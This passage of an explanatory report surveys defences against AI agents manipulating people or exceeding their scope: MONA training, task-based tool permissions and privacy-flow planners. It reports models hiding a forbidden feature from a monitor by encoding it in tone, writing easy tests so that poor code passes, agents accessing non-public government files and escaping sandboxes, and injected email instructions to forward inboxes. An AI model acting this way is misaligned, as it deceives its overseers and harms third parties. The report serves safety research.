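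*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues that a recommender shouldn't avoid all changes to users' preferences, because users often consent to them. For example, someone might use a music service to acquire a taste for jazz. The paper proposes learning users' meta-preferences, which are their preferences about their own preferences. This would respect the jazz listener's wishes, but the designer would again need to tell good influence from bad, a problem the path-specific approach was meant to avoid.

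### MONA and short-sighted training

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, avoid having to name a delicate state. The method's full name is myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, and it modifies reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the rewards that follow it. An agent can therefore learn to spend an early step setting up an undesirable way of earning reward later. MONA credits each action only with its own step:

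ordinary objective = reward now + expected later rewards

MONA objective = reward now + overseer's approval

The overseer, which can be a person or another model, must estimate how useful the action will be for the rest of the task without seeing the action's consequences. The agent can still learn to make long-term plans, but only to the extent that the overseer recognises their steps as useful.

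The MONA paper uses a causal influence diagram to prove that a MONA agent has no instrumental control incentive over later states or rewards. The agent still has an incentive to control the current approval, so it can gain by misleading the overseer about the current step. MONA blocks every channel that runs through later rewards, including harmless ones, whereas a path-specific objective blocks one named channel and keeps the rest of the agent's foresight. MONA therefore relies on the overseer to restore the useful channels.

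One of the experiments resembles the lending cases, except that the agent can hide a forbidden feature from a monitor and pass it on to its own next step. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, rewrote made-up loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to approve each loan using only the rewritten text. Another model penalised any mention of nationality in the rewrite. The researchers built the data so that nationality always indicated the right decision, while income minus expenses did so only 70% of the time.

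With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. The model had learned to convey nationality through tone. In one pair of applications, a teacher earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The rewrite for the Welsh applicant described a "very low debt-to-income ratio", while the one for the English applicant warned that the same figures left very little disposable income. A counterfactual test confirmed that nationality was affecting decisions.

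The MONA agent received the same rewards, but the rewrite got no credit for the later loan decision. The agent scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality made little difference. This is good evidence for the method because the monitor never had to detect the hidden signal.

MONA also helped when the same model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but overly easy tests, then poor code that passed them. Code from the MONA-trained model earned less reward in training but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

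The protection works only if approval doesn't depend on real outcomes. In a variation on the loan experiment, the researchers based approval on the decision a frozen copy of a model made after reading the rewrite. The agent again learned to convey nationality through tone, because the frozen model responded to it. An overseer that based approval on very accurate predictions of the outcome could cause the same problem without noticing, by approving rewrites that lead to high scores for the wrong reason.

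*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examines what happens when a trained model supplies the approval. The agent's task is to push one box into a hole on a small grid. A camera ends the task when it detects the box going in, but the agent can block the camera and score twice.

| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the intended task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
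| MONA with exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from results the MONA team had released. The third comes from a pilot with 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to cheat, so the zero in the last row is weak evidence of safety.

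### Use in large models

The path-specific experiments used toy games and small networks. MONA has been applied to a large language model, but only in two-step tasks. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against training the systems of the time with MONA, because it sacrifices performance and developers could still detect and correct most cheating. Agents have become far more capable since. The researchers expected the method to become more useful once overseers could no longer recognise harmful strategies.

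Ordinary chatbot training already resembles MONA in that people often rate one response at a time. This doesn't stop chatbots from flattering users, since flattery can earn a high rating within a single response. MONA removes only the incentive for schemes that need several steps. An agent that can do serious harm in one step would have to be limited to smaller steps, which may be impractical for a very capable system.

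*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter separation for a system that only makes predictions. Training would use a fixed set of data and would never reward the system for what happens after someone uses its predictions. Developers also could not choose between versions by comparing their results in use. The predictor could still forecast the effects of its own answers, but it would not be rewarded for causing them.

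Bengio and colleagues prove that the chance of training a dangerous predictor is at most the product of two numbers. The first is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error, before training favours some over others, and the second is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If the share were one in a million and training could multiply it by 100, the chance would be at most one in 10,000. The argument that both numbers are small is plausible for harms that need many coordinated errors, but nobody has measured either number. The paper sets out requirements for such a system but does not build one.

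Other work applies related ideas to language models without changing which consequences their training rewards. *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025) uses causal influence in the prompts that guide agents. In *Resist and Update*, Yang and Yeung (2026) try to make a model's answers ignore social pressure, phrasing and prestige but still change in response to genuine evidence. Their method adjusts the model's internal activations towards the answer it would have given without the pressure. That answer serves a similar purpose to the default action in a path-specific objective.

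Yang and Yeung also trained a model only to resist pressure. It learned to resist pressure phrased in new ways, but it almost completely stopped changing its answers when the evidence changed. Fine-tuning taught the model both to resist pressure and to respond to evidence only when the training explicitly covered both.

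## Task-based limits on agents' tools, data and influence

A developer has to retrain an agent to change its objective. Businesses that build agents on another company's model often can't retrain it, so they limit what the agent can do. An agent acts by calling tools, such as an email program or a file browser, and each call includes details such as an email's recipient and text. A rule can allow the calls that a task needs and block the rest.

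Deciding what a task needs is difficult when the user has described it in ordinary language. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) calls this the semantic boundary problem and lists it among the remaining challenges in limiting agents' use of data.

### Permissions written for each task

A fixed list of allowed inputs can work for a model with one job, but an assistant may sort emails and then book flights. Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) point out in *Contextual Agent Security* that deleting an email may be right when the user wants to clear out trash and wrong at other times. In their system, Conseca, a language model writes a new policy for each request and gives a reason for every rule. The model receives only the request and information that the developer trusts, such as email addresses and file names. Ordinary code then checks each action against the policy.

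For example, a user named Alice asks the agent to answer urgent work emails. The policy lets it send email only from Alice, only to work addresses and only with "urgent" in the subject line. It forbids deleting emails, because the task doesn't involve deleting any. A person can use the reason given for each permission to check whether it is relevant to the task. Criterion validation in hiring, by contrast, doesn't require a reason for each feature.

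Tsai and Bagdasarian tried Conseca on 20 office tasks. They also planted an email asking the reader to forward messages about security problems to an employee.

| Policy | Tasks completed, of 20 | Blocked inappropriate forwarding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Fixed: everything except deletion | 12.2 | No |
| Fixed: no changes of any kind | 0 | Yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 | Yes |

Without a policy, the agent forwarded the messages even when the user had only asked it to categorise emails. With Conseca, it could forward them only when the user had asked it to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. The agent completed two fewer tasks on average with Conseca, partly because the policies blocked harmless steps that weren't strictly necessary, such as creating an empty file before writing a summary in it.

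Conseca's policy can't anticipate needs that emerge during the task. If a user asks the agent to do whatever a manager's email requests, the model writing the policy doesn't know what the email contains. Progent, a system that Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe, updates the policy as the agent works. Their main example begins with a user who asks an agent to carry out a to-do list in an email:

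1. A language model writes the first policy, which only allows a search for that email.
2. The list asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's account on Slack, a messaging service. The model proposes permission to read emails, look up the account and post messages. This expands the policy, so it needs approval.
3. The agent learns that the user's Slack name is "alice". The model limits posting to that recipient. This narrows the policy, so it takes effect automatically.
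4. One of the recent emails contains an attacker's instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The agent tries to obey, but no rule allows it to send email, so Progent blocks the call.
5. The agent posts the summary to alice.

The attacker might also fool the model that writes the policy into proposing permission to send email. To catch this, Progent compares the new policy with the old one using a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly. If the new policy would allow any call that the old one didn't, the change needs approval.

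Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in which attackers hide instructions in the material an agent reads. The attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defence and 1.0% with Progent, and the agent completed about as many of its users' tasks as before. These results assume a careless user who approves every policy expansion. When a person reviewed the policies properly, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of policy updates were expansions, so reviewing them would take little of a user's time.

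*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent covers only tool calls and that its guarantees depend on correct policies. The solver can prove that a new policy allows no more than the old one, but not that the old one suited the task. Shi and colleagues also left out of their tests two AgentDojo attacks in which the attacker persuades the agent to book a different but legitimate hotel. Limiting tools does little to stop these attacks, because the agent needs permission to book hotels.

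### Rules about who may receive what

An agent may be allowed to read information that it should not pass on. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) gives the example of a postal address, which is appropriate in a delivery order but not in a request for product support. The usual framework for such cases is contextual integrity, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) explains that this framework describes each flow of information by five things: the person it concerns, the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the terms on which the sender shares it. A flow is appropriate if all five fit the norms of the setting. The European ban on social scoring uses a similar test of whether a score affects people in a context unrelated to the one its data came from.

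An early system, *AirGapAgent* (2024), applied this by having a separate component choose the user data relevant to a task before the agent dealt with outsiders, so their questions couldn't influence the choice. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that also makes the data less precise. A travel company's agent might learn that the customer is leaving from "the Paris area" but not the exact address. Together with a filter on incoming messages, this cut the success rate of attacks on users' privacy from 84% to 10% for GPT-5.

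Agents without such protection often share too much even when nobody attacks them. In *AgentCIScope*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 12 agents 936 tasks involving applications such as email, calendars and shared documents. The share of tasks with a leak ranged from 32.5% for Claude Opus 5 to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, each running in its own developer's agent software. In one case, an agent built on GPT-6 Astra included a sensitive background-check record in an update to a hiring manager about a candidate. The researchers worded the tasks to encourage oversharing, for example by asking for a self-contained briefing, so ordinary requests would probably produce fewer leaks.

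The agents were much better at protecting information that looks sensitive in any setting than information that is sensitive only in certain settings. On average, they leaked credit card details 17.1% of the time and personal preferences 84.7%. They leaked more from calendars than from any other source.

To measure leaks, Guo and colleagues had to define which disclosures were inappropriate. They asked a language model to judge each item as someone strict about privacy, someone pragmatic and someone unconcerned. They kept an item only if all three personas objected to the disclosure, and then checked it against a written privacy policy or law. This makes the labels more reliable but excludes disputed cases, where an agent would most need guidance. Other researchers have surveyed people about which flows of information they consider appropriate, much as Kiviat did for insurance and credit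 data.

### PrivacyFlow step by step

Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues (2026), in *PrivacyFlow*, built a planner that applies contextual integrity before an agent acts. One of their test scenarios involves Cynthia, a plant sitter who needs the door code and a care guide but none of the private facts stored nearby. For a request like this, the planner works in six stages:

1. It rates the sensitivity of the information and looks for moves between settings, such as from a family conversation to a public post.
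2. It drafts a plan and records where each piece of information came from, why someone collected it, whether the task needs it and what each recipient already knows.
3. It predicts what each recipient could work out by combining the new information with that knowledge.
4. It checks every flow, including these predicted inferences, against the norms of the setting where the information originated.
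5. It approves the plan, blocks it or asks the user. It can also send the plan back for changes, preferably to leave information out, or else to make it vaguer or mask it.
6. A separate agent carries out the approved plan.

The third stage covers inferred information, which many of the rules on inputs leave out. In an earlier trial, an agent sent a manager a meeting agenda that mentioned "remediation actions". The agenda didn't mention the confidential audit of the manager's work, but the manager could have guessed from that phrase that there was one.

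Staab and colleagues tested the planner on 986 sequences of about six tasks each. The table gives results without and with PrivacyFlow for four of the six models.

| Model | Tasks with a leak | Sequences with no leak | Average task success, from 0 to 1 | Sequences with no leak and every task fully completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10.5% → 5.0% | 52.9% → 75.1% | 0.970 → 0.942 | 46.1% → 54.0% |
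| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.8% → 3.4% | 51.6% → 81.7% | 0.846 → 0.759 | 21.1% → 21.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 16.6% → 4.9% | 38.3% → 75.3% | 0.922 → 0.766 | 26.8% → 19.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 30.5% → 6.0% | 14.6% → 69.8% | 0.902 → 0.716 | 9.5% → 12.4% |

A modest leak rate per task adds up over a sequence. If an agent avoids a leak in 89.5% of tasks, and leaks are independent, it avoids leaks in all six tasks of a sequence only 51% of the time (0.895⁶). This is close to the 52.9% measured for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

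PrivacyFlow greatly reduced leaks for every model, but GPT-5.4 completed fewer sequences in full without a leak when it used the planner (last column). Protecting privacy doesn't seem to require this loss, because the researchers designed every task so that an agent could complete it without leaking anything. They examined 240 tasks that Gemini 3.8 Flash failed only with the planner. In 201 of them, no leak occurred with or without the planner. Usually, the plan had left out details the task needed.

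Telling an agent to protect privacy worked much worse than PrivacyFlow. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the instruction lowered task success as much as PrivacyFlow did but prevented almost no leaks. Asking the user helps, but can defeat the purpose of having an agent. If leaks the user approved aren't counted, the share of GPT-5.4's sequences with no leak and at least moderate task success rises from 69.9% to 98.2%, but the agent consulted the user in 89.4% of tasks. The user was simulated by a language model that accepted most proposals, so real people might refuse more often.

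Unlike Progent, PrivacyFlow doesn't enforce its decisions with code. The agent in the final stage receives the approved plan as guidance and can depart from it. The planner also sometimes misjudges what is relevant. In half of the 200 failures the researchers examined, it had chosen information more revealing than the task required, such as a full street address for someone who only needed to confirm a postcode.

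### A travel agent and a hotel clerk

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a hotel for a conference in Lisbon and get a good price. A policy written for this task would let the agent read the user's calendar for the conference dates and email the hotel. It would block access to the user's medical file, because the task doesn't require it.

| Action | Tool permissions | Rules on sharing information |
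|---|---|---|
| Read the calendar for the conference dates | Allowed | Allowed |
| Open the medical file | Blocked | Blocked |
| Email the clerk the dates and ask for a discount | Allowed | Allowed |
| Email the clerk and threaten bad reviews unless the price falls | Allowed | Allowed |

The threat passes both checks because it goes to an approved recipient and reveals nothing private. In Progent's main example, the rule for Slack messages specifies the recipient but doesn't restrict the text. A rule could forbid the phrase "bad review", but the agent could make the same threat in other words.

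Access rules settle the first two actions more clearly, though not perfectly. The calendar might contain an entry such as "oncology, 9 a.m.", which would reveal health information that the ban on the medical file was meant to keep from the agent. A tool that returned only free and busy times would avoid this.

A developer could also restrict the form of the emails. Abdelnabi and colleagues do this for incoming messages. Their filter converts a travel company's message into fixed fields, such as the price per night and the star rating, so sales pressure can't reach the user's agent. Requiring the agent's own messages to the hotel to fit similar fields would prevent it from threatening the clerk, but also from explaining that the guest uses a wheelchair and needs to know whether the lift works.

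Removing the agent's incentive to influence the clerk, as a path-specific objective might, would not help either, because asking politely for a discount is also an attempt to influence the clerk. The rule has to distinguish between acceptable and unacceptable ways of using the same channel.

### Written rules on scope and influence

AI companies address such cases in documents that describe how their models should behave. Under the 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), an agent working on its own should stay within a scope of autonomy that it shares with the people it works for. The scope covers the subgoals it may pursue, the tools and access it may use, the side effects it may cause and when it must stop and ask. Side effects include effects on third parties, so the rule covers the clerk.

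The user in Lisbon, however, didn't say how hard the agent should bargain. Under OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, agents should fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling their effects on the real world. Most people would understand that "get a good price" doesn't authorise threats. It is less obvious whether the agent may invent a competing offer, as some human negotiators do. That would depend on other parts of the Spec, such as its rules on honesty.

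Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) tells Claude not to exploit people's psychological weaknesses or bypass their reasoning. Claude may appeal to someone's emotions or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. The document also suggests that something has probably gone wrong if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone.

This limits the means Claude can use to relevant ones. Claude could tell the clerk that a nearby hotel charges €20 less, if that is true, because the clerk has good reason to consider it when setting a price. It could not invent an illness to win sympathy. A real illness is a harder case because it is relevant to a request for a quiet room but arguably not to a request for a discount, and mentioning it would also reveal private information. As with data, the developer has not defined "relevant", so the model has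 to apply it case by case.

Developers train models to follow these documents, but no program checks an email against them before the agent sends it. Observing a model's behavior is therefore the only way to find out how well it complies.

### Agents that exceeded their scope in 2026

Anthropic has tested whether its models stay within a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. When it released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, it reported that the model was less likely to escape in controlled tests (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). Such tests can't show how often a model would leave its permitted environment in ordinary use, partly because the model may recognise that it is being tested.

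Agents also exceed their scope outside such tests. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into the Australian government's Medicare Statistics Portal during a health research task, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised OpenAI's response.

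Medicare statistics may well have been relevant to health research, so a rule that required only relevance to the task might have allowed the agent to use them. But the agent had no authority to obtain the non-public files. In the hotel example, by contrast, the agent has the right to email the clerk but misuses it.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Claude's task was to attack systems, so it may have acted within the scope it was given, though not within the scope the testers intended.

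### What logs and model inspection can verify

A log of tool calls can show which files an agent opened, which systems it reached and what it sent to whom. An auditor can compare this record with the agent's permissions. Inspecting the model can't replace the log, because the model's internals don't record its past actions or who authorised them.

A log is useful only if people collect all of it and search it well. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three of the four incidents. The fourth was in a set of transcripts it had overlooked. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked most suspicious, and found no further cases as serious. Outsiders also depend on the company that holds the logs. Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way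 too long’* (2026) reports that Australian officials were furious that OpenAI took months to tell them about the Medicare breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports delays within the government as well.

Logs are much weaker evidence of what an agent relied on. Suppose the travel agent sees "oncology, 9 a.m." in the calendar and books a hotel next to a hospital. The log shows that it read the calendar and made the booking, and no message contains anything private. The agent's written reasoning might mention only the price, just as the loan and résumé models often did not mention features that had changed their decisions.

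An auditor with access to the model's internals could neutralise its representation of illness and see whether it still chose the same hotel, as Karvonen and Marks did with race in hiring. Someone without that access could rerun the task with "dentist" in place of "oncology". The rerun needs the same emails, prices and vacancies as the original. Staab and colleagues' benchmark allows this because its events follow a fixed timeline, but a real inbox and a hotel's prices and vacancies keep changing.

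Inspection could also help explain Anthropic's four incidents. The logs show that Claude reached real systems, but not whether it still believed they were simulated. If it did, the main remedy is a better sandbox, but if it recognised they were real and continued anyway, the model needs different training. Claude's written reasoning gives some evidence of which happened, and a reliable way to read the model's internal representation of its situation would give more.

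The log is a better source than the model's internals for checking the email to the hotel clerk. It contains the full text, so a reader can recognise a threat, and can check whether an appeal was accurate by comparing the agent's claims about the guest with the files it had read. Neither source shows whether the appeal was relevant to the price of a room, so someone has to judge that separately.
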